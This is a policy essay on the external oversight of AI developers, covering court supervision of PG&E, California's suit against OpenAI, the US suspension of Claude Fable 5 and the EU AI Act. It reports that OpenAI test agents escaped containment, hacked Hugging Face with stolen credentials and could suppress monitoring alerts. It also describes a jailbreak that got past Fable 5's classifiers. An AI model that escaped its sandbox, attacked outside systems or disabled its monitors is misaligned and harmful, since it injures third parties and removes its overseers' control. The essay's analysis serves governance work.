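- published decisions with reasons, and a public response from the company to both decisions and advice

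They praise Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as innovative but object that its governing agreement is secret and that its trustees serve only one-year terms. They want oversight of AI to start before a catastrophe, but they don't say which decisions should be binding or whether the oversight body could stop a company from training or releasing a model.

Nossel's proposal is closer to what the Board does now. She was responding to the "constitution" in which Anthropic sets out the values it wants its model Claude to have. She thinks users should be able to contest harmful answers and unexplained refusals, and an independent body should publish reasoned decisions.

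Another proposal, excerpted by The Living Library, would give each AI developer an internal court to interpret the ambiguous rules its models follow, with rulings that build up into precedent. The excerpt calls this far better suited to AI than the Oversight Board is. The court might well make the rules clearer, but it would be part of the company and so would not be an outside check on it.

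## Court supervision: Pacific Gas and Electric, and California's suit against OpenAI

Meta volunteered to obey the Oversight Board, but a company can't opt out of a court's orders. American judges have supervised prisons, schools, police departments and, for five years, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the utility that supplies much of northern and central California. In November 2026 California's attorney general asked a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices after its AI agents hacked another company.

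### How a court comes to supervise an institution

Somebody has to bring a case before a judge can start inspecting a company, even one that looks dangerous, and the kind of case determines what the judge can order.

| Form | How it begins | Who runs the institution |
|---|---|---|
| Injunction | A judge orders a defendant to do or stop doing something, usually after finding that it broke the law | The institution, which faces punishment for contempt if it disobeys |
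| Consent decree | The two sides settle, and the judge turns their agreement into an order | The institution, on terms it accepted |
| Probation | A court convicts the institution of a crime and attaches conditions to the sentence | The institution, which risks a new sentence if it breaks the conditions |
| Monitor | The judge appoints an outsider to inspect and report, usually to check one of the orders above | The institution |
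| Receiver | The judge decides that lesser orders have failed and puts an outsider in charge | The receiver |

Receivers are rare because a judge who appoints one takes responsibility for running the institution. Judge Thelton Henderson put medical care in California's prisons under a receiver after finding in 2005 that a prisoner was dying needlessly every six or seven days and that the state had not made the improvements it had agreed to. The receiver took over in 2006, and the receivership was still in place in 2025.

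#### Three standards of review

Under every form except receivership, the institution keeps making decisions, and the standard of review determines how readily the judge may overturn one.

Suppose a developer tests a model's hacking skills overnight with one engineer on watch, and an expert testifies that the test needed two. A judge who decides afresh rules, on the evidence, whether one engineer was enough. A judge who reviews for reasonableness asks whether a careful company could have thought one was enough, even if the judge would have chosen two. Under the most deferential standard, the judge asks only whether a qualified person actually exercised professional judgement.

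This last standard comes from *Youngberg v. Romeo* (1982). Nicholas Romeo, a man with a profound intellectual disability, lived in a Pennsylvania state institution, where he suffered at least 63 injuries in just over two years. Staff also tied him to a bed or chair for long periods. His mother sued, and the Supreme Court held that he had a constitutional right to reasonable safety, freedom from unreasonable restraint, and whatever training those two things required. But it ruled that courts must presume a professional's decision valid. The professional is liable only for a "substantial departure from accepted professional judgment, practice, or standards" so large that it shows the decision did not rest on professional judgement at all.

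The Court reasoned that judges and juries know less than professionals about caring for such patients. The standard leaves most mistakes uncorrected, because courts let a poor choice stand if it falls within the range the profession accepts. It doesn't protect a choice unless a qualified person made it. It also requires a profession with accepted standards. Medicine has them, but people have been testing AI agents that can hack for only a few years, so a developer would struggle to show what the accepted practice is.

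### PG&E's five years on probation

On 9 September 2010 a PG&E gas pipeline exploded under San Bruno, a suburb of San Francisco, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes. In 2016 a federal jury convicted the company of five counts of knowingly violating pipeline safety rules and one count of obstructing the accident investigation. In January 2017 Judge Henderson imposed the maximum fine of $3 million and five years of probation, the longest term federal law allows. PG&E took in about $17 billion a year, so the probation was the more serious part of the sentence.

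PG&E could not commit further crimes and had to pay for a monitor. The monitor, former US deputy attorney general Mark Filip, worked with a team from his law firm and first concentrated on gas safety and the company's ethics programme. He could inspect, ask questions and recommend changes, but only the judge could order PG&E to make them.

Henderson retired in 2017 and Judge William Alsup took over the case. That October, PG&E's power lines started a series of wildfires that killed more than 20 people. In November 2018 a worn hook broke on a transmission tower almost a century old, and the resulting Camp Fire destroyed the town of Paradise and killed 85. Fires started by PG&E's electric grid had now killed far more people than the gas explosion that led to its probation.

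#### The proposal of January 2019

Alsup proposed new conditions in an order dated 9 January 2019. Before the summer, PG&E would have to inspect its entire grid again, repair weak equipment, and remove or trim every tree that could fall onto a line in a high wind. During the fire season, it could send electricity only through the parts of the grid it had determined to be safe in the wind conditions at the time. Alsup wanted PG&E to cause no wildfires in 2019. He expected power cuts and considered them a minor harm compared with more deaths.

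PG&E replied two weeks later that the inspections and tree work would cost between $75 billion and $150 billion. It said it would have to remove about 100 million trees, find more than 650,000 workers and, to pay for the work in one year, charge customers more than five times its usual rates. PG&E opposed the order, and its estimate assumed the most literal reading of it. But even a tenth of the estimate would have been $7.5 billion to $15 billion, and the upper figure is close to the company's yearly revenue. PG&E filed for bankruptcy six days after its reply, mainly because of what it might owe fire victims.

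The California Public Utilities Commission, the state body that regulates PG&E's safety and prices, objected that these matters were under its jurisdiction. It was already reviewing the wildfire plans that a 2018 state law required utilities to make. A power cut can also kill people, for example by stopping medical equipment at home or the pumps that supply water to firefighters. The commission can hear from everyone a shut-off affects, while a criminal court mostly hears from prosecutors and the defendant. But PG&E's lines had decayed under the commission's supervision, so Alsup had reason to doubt that the usual regulator would be enough.

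Federal law also limited the judge. A probation condition must relate reasonably to the crime or the offender's history and restrict the offender no more than is reasonably necessary, so he could more easily enforce safety rules that already applied to PG&E than write new ones.

#### The terms Alsup adopted

Alsup gave up both proposals. His order of 3 April 2019 required PG&E to:

- obey the existing state and federal rules on trees near power lines
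- meet the targets in the wildfire plan it had submitted to the state
- keep accurate records of its tree work and report to the monitor every month
- provide enough money and staff for the work
- pay no dividends until it complied with the tree rules

The monitor would check the work through unannounced inspections. Alsup also made PG&E's directors visit Paradise and San Bruno.

Holding PG&E to its own plan largely avoided the earlier objections. PG&E could hardly call its own targets impossible. The commission still decided whether the plan was adequate, so the judge had to decide only whether PG&E had done what it promised. The weakness was that PG&E chose how to measure its progress. The plan measured the most intensive tree clearing by miles of power line. In 2020 PG&E met its mileage target, but the commission found that less than 5% of the work had been on the 20 lines PG&E ranked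 as most dangerous.

The monitor's inspectors found other problems that did not appear in PG&E's own figures. PG&E relied on contractors both to find dangerous trees and to cut them. When the inspectors walked along lines the contractors had supposedly cleared, they found missed trees. In 2020 Alsup therefore had PG&E employ more inspectors of its own to check the contractors.

The April order did not require PG&E to shut off power, but in October 2019 the company cut off more than two million people during high winds. Crews later found hundreds of places where the wind had damaged equipment or blown branches into the wires. Some of these would probably have started fires if the power had been on. But PG&E kept one transmission line running in Sonoma County, where a cable broke and started the Kincade Fire, which destroyed 374 buildings. In 2021 Alsup considered making PG&E take account of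 tall trees when it chose which lines to shut off. The commission warned that this would cause many more blackouts in some rural counties, and he did not impose the condition.

#### "A continuing menace"

Alsup published a final report on 19 January 2022, a few days before the probation ended. He wrote that PG&E had gone on a "crime spree" and would emerge from probation as "a continuing menace to California". By his count, PG&E had started at least 31 wildfires during the five years of probation, which burned nearly 1.5 million acres and 23,956 structures and killed 113 people. He put much of the blame on PG&E's use of contractors for inspections and tree work.

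These figures are a poor measure of the conditions he imposed. More than 100 of the 113 people died in the fires of 2017 and 2018, when the court was supervising PG&E mainly over gas. The Zogg Fire of 2020, which started when a pine fell on a line, killed four. But most of the acreage burned in the later period. The Dixie Fire of July 2021 burned about 960,000 acres after a fir fell against a line, and PG&E's worker reached the spot about ten hours after the first sign of trouble. Drought made the fires of 2020 and 2021 worse, and nobody knows how many more there would have been without the shut-offs and the monitor. PG&E said it had become safer. Its gas network, which was the original reason for the probation, had no accident on the scale of San Bruno during those years.

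Court supervision did not protect PG&E from further punishment. In June 2020, while still on probation, the company pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over the Camp Fire. It also agreed to pay fire victims about $13.5 billion, half of it in shares.

### California v. OpenAI

#### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of an AI agent, a model that can carry out tasks by itself, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. According to state attorneys general in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), the agent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. OpenAI had switched off the filters (classifiers) that stop the public versions of its models from doing high-risk hacking.

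Copies of the agent escaped and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and other software for developers. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to reach its servers. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. OpenAI has said it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments and faster intervention when models misbehave, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

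#### What the state alleges

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it oversees, OpenAI Group, in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, failed to follow its internal policies, and missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents were getting out and misusing other people's computers.

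OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are the company's own reports of lost control, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some of the incidents were serious, though. The state alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI, and that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

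The first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice is unlawful if it breaks another law, such as a ban on entering computer systems without permission. A statement can be fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, and the state doesn't have to prove that any particular customer relied on it. Bonta argues that OpenAI's assurances about secure test environments and constant monitoring were misleading in this way.

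The second claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct, such as polluting a river, that unreasonably harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the danger unsafe testing poses to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs its social value.

Nuisance law has given California judges broad powers before. In a case about lead paint in old houses, a trial judge ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund to remove it. In 2017 an appeals court reduced the number of houses covered but upheld most of the ruling, and told the judge to hold a hearing on a suitable receiver for the fund. Courts elsewhere have been more cautious. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, partly because it did not want to extend nuisance law to the sale of a lawful product. That ruling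 would help OpenAI less than it would help a drug maker, because California is suing OpenAI over the company's own tests.

#### The orders California wants

The state wants an injunction and abatement of the nuisance, meaning OpenAI would have to remove the danger. It also wants OpenAI to return money or property it gained through unfair competition and to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. It seeks civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

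If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would come to $200,000 per defendant, which would hardly matter to OpenAI. But courts can count each deceptive statement separately. Johnson & Johnson had to pay California $302 million over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants because the courts found more than 200,000 violations. The injunction could still cost OpenAI more than any penalty, since it could slow the training and testing of new models.

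The judge could probably appoint a monitor, although none appears in the complaint's title or in press accounts of the remedies. The phrase "other equitable relief" is broad, and the Unfair Competition Law expressly lets a court go much further and appoint a receiver where necessary to prevent an unfair practice.

Bonta already has some influence over OpenAI's internal decisions. When he allowed the company to restructure in 2025, he signed a binding agreement with it that requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to POLITICO reporting relayed in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The agreement was in force during the July tests, so the committee either did not examine the test environment closely enough or was not responsible for examining it.

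#### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri complained that the lawsuit seemed to "single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the leading AI companies had found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem, and that its steps included publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards.

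The argument that every company has this problem is a fair complaint about whom Bonta chose to sue, but a weak legal defence. In 1932, a federal appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable because the boats had no working radios to warn them of a storm, even though few tugboats had them. The court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta said in September his office was also examining Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI.

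The two sides also disagree about how open OpenAI has been. Pusateri says OpenAI has engaged constructively with the office of California Attorney General Bonta. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The lawsuit gives the state a stronger way to get evidence, because the judge can order OpenAI to hand over documents and its staff to testify under oath. The outside assessors who work with OpenAI have only the access that their agreements give them.

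The case is at an early stage. No court had ruled on the allegations when IBTimes UK reported on the suit. *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (The News International, 2026) reports that on 22 November Bonta was still explaining in his newsletter why he had filed it.

Four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, have brought a separate and broader suit under the same law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies, and argues that they "must be stopped". The nonprofits quote the companies' own warnings, including Anthropic's statement to investors that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover. These warnings support their request for an injunction, because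 courts are more willing to forbid conduct when money could not repair the harm. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice.

#### What a judge would have to decide

In California, a judge decides unfair competition cases without a jury, even when the state seeks penalties. The judge would decide independently whether OpenAI broke the law and would not have to give its engineers the deference that *Youngberg* required for professionals.

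A company that wants to know how dangerous a model could be has to test it without filters, since thieves or clever users might get around them, so switching off the classifiers is probably not the strongest point against OpenAI. But the test environment alone then has to contain the model. The judge would have to find out what OpenAI did to check that the environment was sealed and what its staff saw in the weeks before the attack, and decide whether a careful company would have stopped the tests at that point. On the nuisance claim, the judge would also have to decide whether a risk of future attacks on unknown victims counts as harm to a considerable number of people.

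If the state wins, the judge has to write an order that OpenAI can follow and a court can enforce. The order could forbid a result, such as any agent entering an outside system without permission. That leaves the methods to OpenAI, but the court could punish a violation only after somebody had been hacked. The order could instead prescribe methods, such as having outsiders try to break out of each test environment before OpenAI uses it, and keeping someone on duty who can cut the connection. Prescribed methods may go out of date quickly. According to the Associated Press, Bonta's complaint notes that OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off.

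The judge could also hold OpenAI to its own safety policies, as Alsup held PG&E to its wildfire plan. This would suit a judge who knows little about AI, and the state already claims that OpenAI broke those policies. But a state commission reviewed PG&E's plan, while OpenAI can rewrite its policies itself, so the order would have to stop OpenAI from weakening them without the court's permission.

OpenAI may argue that this is a job for legislators or a specialist regulator. California courts sometimes decline to issue orders under the Unfair Competition Law that would require them to do a regulator's work. If the judge does issue any of these orders, a monitor with technical staff would be useful. OpenAI's own monitoring did not alert it to the attack in July, so a court that relied on the company's reports might also learn about a later attack from the victim.

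## The US government and the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in 2026

California has to convince a judge before it can change how OpenAI tests its models. The US Commerce Department acted much faster against Anthropic in June 2026. Three days after the company released Claude Fable 5, the department sent a letter barring foreigners from using it, and Anthropic withdrew the model from all customers for about 18 days. President Trump had just signed an executive order on reviewing new AI models before release, but those reviews were voluntary, and the department relied on export law instead.

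### The executive order of 2 June

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, already tested some models for security risks. It did so under voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and in May it announced expanded agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026).

Tech Policy Press reports that some officials wanted to go further and publicly compared their plans to an "FDA for AI". The order Trump signed on 2 June did not create such a system. An earlier draft would have asked developers to submit models up to 90 days before release. Industry representatives objected that this would slow them down, and the final version reduced the period to 30 days, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026).

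The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government up to 30 days' access before releasing a covered model to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to select those partners.

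This procedure does not let the government refuse a release. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing. However, another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, and a third says the order gives nobody a right they can enforce in court. A developer therefore couldn't rely on the order to stop an agency from requiring a licence under a different law.

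### Release and suspension

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers to block dangerous requests. Before the release, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to get around these safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), none found a "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks a wide range of the hacking abilities the safeguards are meant to block. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release.

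Anthropic received the department's letter at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the restriction covered Anthropic's foreign employees. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that Lutnick did not order a general shutdown. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

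Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department control emerging technologies essential to national security. One expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. Others doubted that it applied, because people usually use AI models remotely, and the export rules do not control remote access. Anthropic complied, which left that question unanswered.

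Reports differ on whether Lutnick gave a reason. Reuters reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (The Straits Times, 2026) that his letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could use the models. Bloomberg, which also saw a copy, reported in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (The Straits Times) that he did not say why the restrictions were necessary. Both reports can be true if the letter named a danger but did not explain why these two models posed it. Anthropic said the letter contained no specific details and that officials had given it only verbal evidence.

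The evidence came from Amazon, which also sells access to Anthropic's models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence firm, gives a more alarming account, in which the technique opened access to Mythos 5 and made the White House worry about China. Since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, the two accounts may describe the same finding. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos.

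### How the models came back

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter supporting Anthropic on 14 June. The company's technical staff met officials almost every day. On 26 June, Lutnick let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

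Two things had changed by then. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, although it also interrupted more harmless coding requests. It had also made several promises to the government:

- early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards
- staff to work alongside government testers
- quick warnings about significant jailbreaks
- computing power for government testing and research

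The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that the department acted after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out*. He did not say whether the classifier or the commitments had persuaded him. Anthropic says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own specialists saw no great weakness in the model Lutnick had restricted.

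### Two judgements of the same jailbreak

Anthropic and the government seem to agree that Amazon got around a safeguard. They disagree about how much that mattered.

Anthropic never claimed that its safeguards were perfect, and it doubts that any developer can prevent every jailbreak. It tried to ensure that each jailbreak would unlock very little or be very hard to find, and it monitored use to catch those that succeeded. It thought these measures made Fable 5 about as risky as models already on the market. After the suspension, it gave Amazon's task to other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If these tests are sound, attackers could still use other models to do everything that Amazon had shown Fable 5 could do.

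The government has not published a reply, but it could reasonably argue that one minor jailbreak might be a sign of more serious ones. Amazon's researchers got past a safeguard within three days of the release. A foreign intelligence service could spend months looking for something worse and would not report what it found. Anthropic describes the underlying model as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts.

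This argument is weaker because the government had tested the safeguards before the release and Anthropic had said publicly that some jailbreaks were likely. An official who accepted that risk on 9 June would need a strong reason to reject it on 12 June, and a jailbreak of the kind Anthropic describes isn't one. Amazon's findings may have been worse than Anthropic's description. Anthropic's first statement mentioned only minor, already known vulnerabilities, and its later account added the exploit code.

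### The limited release of GPT-5.6

By late June, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, had asked OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic, to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

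OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the company thought it might have to release the model in stages, but did not expect the government to approve each customer. The limited release began on 26 June with around 20 companies. Axios reports that the government had approved these companies, while OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" their participation with the government.

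Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. No law required OpenAI to agree, but Anthropic's newest models were still under export controls when it did, so OpenAI had reason to think that refusing would be risky. DW reports that OpenAI also said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

After further testing by CAISI, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. A source told Axios that the administration had approved the release. A White House official denied this in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. The official cited the June order's rule against mandatory licensing. Eight days earlier, however, Lutnick had lifted a licence requirement and announced that the government had helped to approve Fable 5.

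### Had a voluntary scheme become licensing?

In late June, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that it had. Ball has ties to OpenAI, which had a commercial interest in lighter restrictions, and he opens the essay by saying that it is not an official or unofficial view of the company.

Ball argued that the June order in practice required developers to get permission for public releases. He thought nobody, including the administration, knew what developers had to do to get it. Without a standard, he argued, officials would refuse every request, and any standard might stay secret because the order relied on classified tests. He also doubted that the government had the experts to write a good standard.

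He was wrong about the refusals. Within about two weeks of his essay, Fable 5 was back and GPT-5.6 was on general release, before the government had finished its framework. But his main complaint still holds, because other developers could learn almost nothing from either decision about what their own models would need.

Ball also described the harms of delay. Developers earn back much of the cost of training a model in the few months before competitors catch up. They also need to observe large numbers of real users to learn which safeguards work and which merely annoy people. He thought power could become dangerously concentrated if only a few powerful organisations are allowed to use the best models.

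He nevertheless considered the government's security concerns legitimate and said something had to be done about catastrophic risks. The government argued that a staged release of GPT-5.6 would let American intelligence agencies find threats before hostile governments got the model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026). The government's approach also had the advantage of speed, because Congress had not passed a law for blocking unsafe models and a department that waited for one would have had no answer to a serious jailbreak in the meantime.

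Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. It had held back an earlier version of Mythos as too dangerous for wide release, and the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus said that "eventually a government takes you at your word". He added that past attempts to restrict exports of software such as encryption had mostly failed.

Some observers suspected that the suspension was revenge. Kahn (2026) recalls in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models in February, after the company refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use them for any lawful purpose. The request to OpenAI two weeks after the suspension is some evidence that officials were worried about powerful models in general. But Anthropic received an order rather than a request, and without published reasons, nobody outside the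 government can tell how much of that difference was due to the risk rather than the contract dispute.

### What the uncertainty does inside a developer

The uncertainty also affects the staff preparing a developer's next release. With a published government test, they could run it themselves and postpone the release if the model failed. After June they knew only that officials had objected to one jailbreak. The safest response was to block that technique and similar ones, which may do little against a foreign intelligence service that uses another method.

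Written reasons would also show which part of the safety case had failed. If officials thought the safeguards needed more testing, Anthropic could do it. But if they believed no foreigner should use a model this good at hacking, more testing would be pointless, and the company would have to decide whether such a model was worth building.

Lutnick's licence requirement applied "until further notice", so Anthropic had more reason to concede with each week the model was off the market, even if its engineers were right. The people who negotiate with the government also tend to take over such decisions from those who assess the model.

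Anthropic could have applied for a licence, and the letter explained how. The export rules also allow a company to appeal many decisions, but the appeal goes to an under secretary in the same department, who would have had to review a letter signed by the department's head. The 2018 Act excludes the usual way of challenging an agency's decision in federal court. A company can still argue in court that the department exceeded its powers, but the case could take much longer than 18 days.

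The suspension may also discourage people from reporting weaknesses. Amazon's report led to the withdrawal of a model that, according to Anthropic, hundreds of millions of people could use. Researchers who find a minor jailbreak may now hesitate before telling the government, particularly if they work for the developer. Anthropic has promised to report significant ones, but the industry has no agreed way to measure significance. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it is drafting a scale based on four questions:

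- How much can an attacker do that other tools don't already allow?
- How many kinds of attack does the jailbreak help with?
- How much work does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily can somebody find or obtain it?

With a published scale, a developer and an official could argue about the same things. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on at least the first question. But the companies would be writing the test that the government might use to judge them, and someone would still have to decide what score is too high.

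It is also unclear who would answer for a mistake. If Fable 5 helped someone carry out a major attack, Anthropic could point to Lutnick's statement that the government had approved the model. The government could reply that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies", as the White House official said of GPT-5.6.

### The framework and CAISI since the summer

The order's 60 days ended on 1 August. A few days earlier, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reported that it was still unclear how the reviews would work, which models they would cover and whether they were truly voluntary. An official then told CBS News the framework was final, according to *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House had still not published the framework by 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*,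 called it a "de facto" licensing system. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had seen it or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with other governments.

CAISI was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, after an executive order told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". It has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has been filling in. Ball wrote in June that the staff had reportedly spent much of the spring under a stop-work order, unable even to communicate with other agencies. That restriction must have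 eased by the time the staff tested Fable 5's new safeguards and GPT-5.6.

The center has also stopped publishing reports on how safely particular models perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Developers cannot easily learn from the center's past judgements if it keeps them secret. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress inconvenient findings, while others hope that the connection will bring the center more influence and money.

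It still helps write guidance, and on 16 October it published ten voluntary practices with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency for incidents in which AI agents evade their operators' controls during training or testing. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), developers following the practices should assess the risks first, and start or resume work only when their own leadership is satisfied. Both the practices and the White House Accord of September leave the decision with the company. The Commerce Department's powers under the 2018 Act do not depend on any of these arrangements, so a developer that follows all of them could still receive a letter like Lutnick's.

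## Laws in force in the European Union and the American states

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, which enforces the European Union's AI Act, has also been able to take an AI model off the market. Unlike the US Commerce Department in June, it has to give its reasons and normally hear from the company first. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on advanced models, but none lets an official or an outside reviewer block a release because the model is unsafe.

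### One model under the AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". Article 51 presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold, but the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

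Article 55 requires the developer to test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act gives few details on how to do this. Those are in the safety and security chapter of a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole Code, xAI signed only that chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign has to show the Commission in some other way that it complies with the Act.

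If the developer in the example has signed, it first writes a framework that sets out how it will assess risks and what level it will accept. It then assesses the model for at least four dangers: help with weapons of mass destruction, help with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over the model. The developer's own staff write the assessment.

#### When outsiders have to test the model

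The Code also requires testing by independent outside evaluators, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. To claim this exception, the developer must show, among other things, that the new model scores no higher on relevant quick tests and that no known difference between the two models is likely to raise the risk. A model that is clearly more capable than its predecessors is unlikely to qualify, so the exception mostly covers smaller models and minor updates.

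The other exception applies if the developer looked early enough, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and still found nobody qualified. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is more worrying because few organisations can do the work and the developer judges who is qualified. The developer also negotiates the terms of access, which could put off a good evaluator.

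Evaluators under the Code test the model itself, so they can find a danger that the developer's tests missed. The developer, not the evaluators, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable by its own criteria, and it promises in the Code to go ahead only if it is.

#### What the AI Office receives

The developer sends a Model Report, which is close to a safety case, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report describes the model, the risks, the tests and the safeguards, and explains why the developer thinks it can proceed. It also includes any available reports from the outside evaluators and the developer's reasons for choosing those evaluators. If there were no evaluators, the developer has to say which exception applied.

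The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the developer may send a shorter interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 working days later. The public could therefore use the model for three weeks before the AI Office sees the complete argument for its safety.

The Act does not require the developer to wait for an answer from the AI Office before release. The developer alone decides whether to release, and a lack of response does not count as approval, so the developer would have little basis for telling a court that the regulator had agreed with it.

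### What the Commission can do afterwards

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models come mainly from four articles of the Act:

| Article | Power | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | The request must state its legal basis and purpose |
| 92 | Test the model, if necessary with outside experts and access to source code | The documents are not enough to judge compliance, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk |
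| 93 | Require safeguards, or have the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The measure must be necessary and appropriate |
| 101 | Fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently |

A panel of independent scientists can start this process by sending the AI Office an alert about a particular model. The AI Office may then open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to add safeguards, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. The design of the safeguards is therefore left largely to the developer, who understands the model best.

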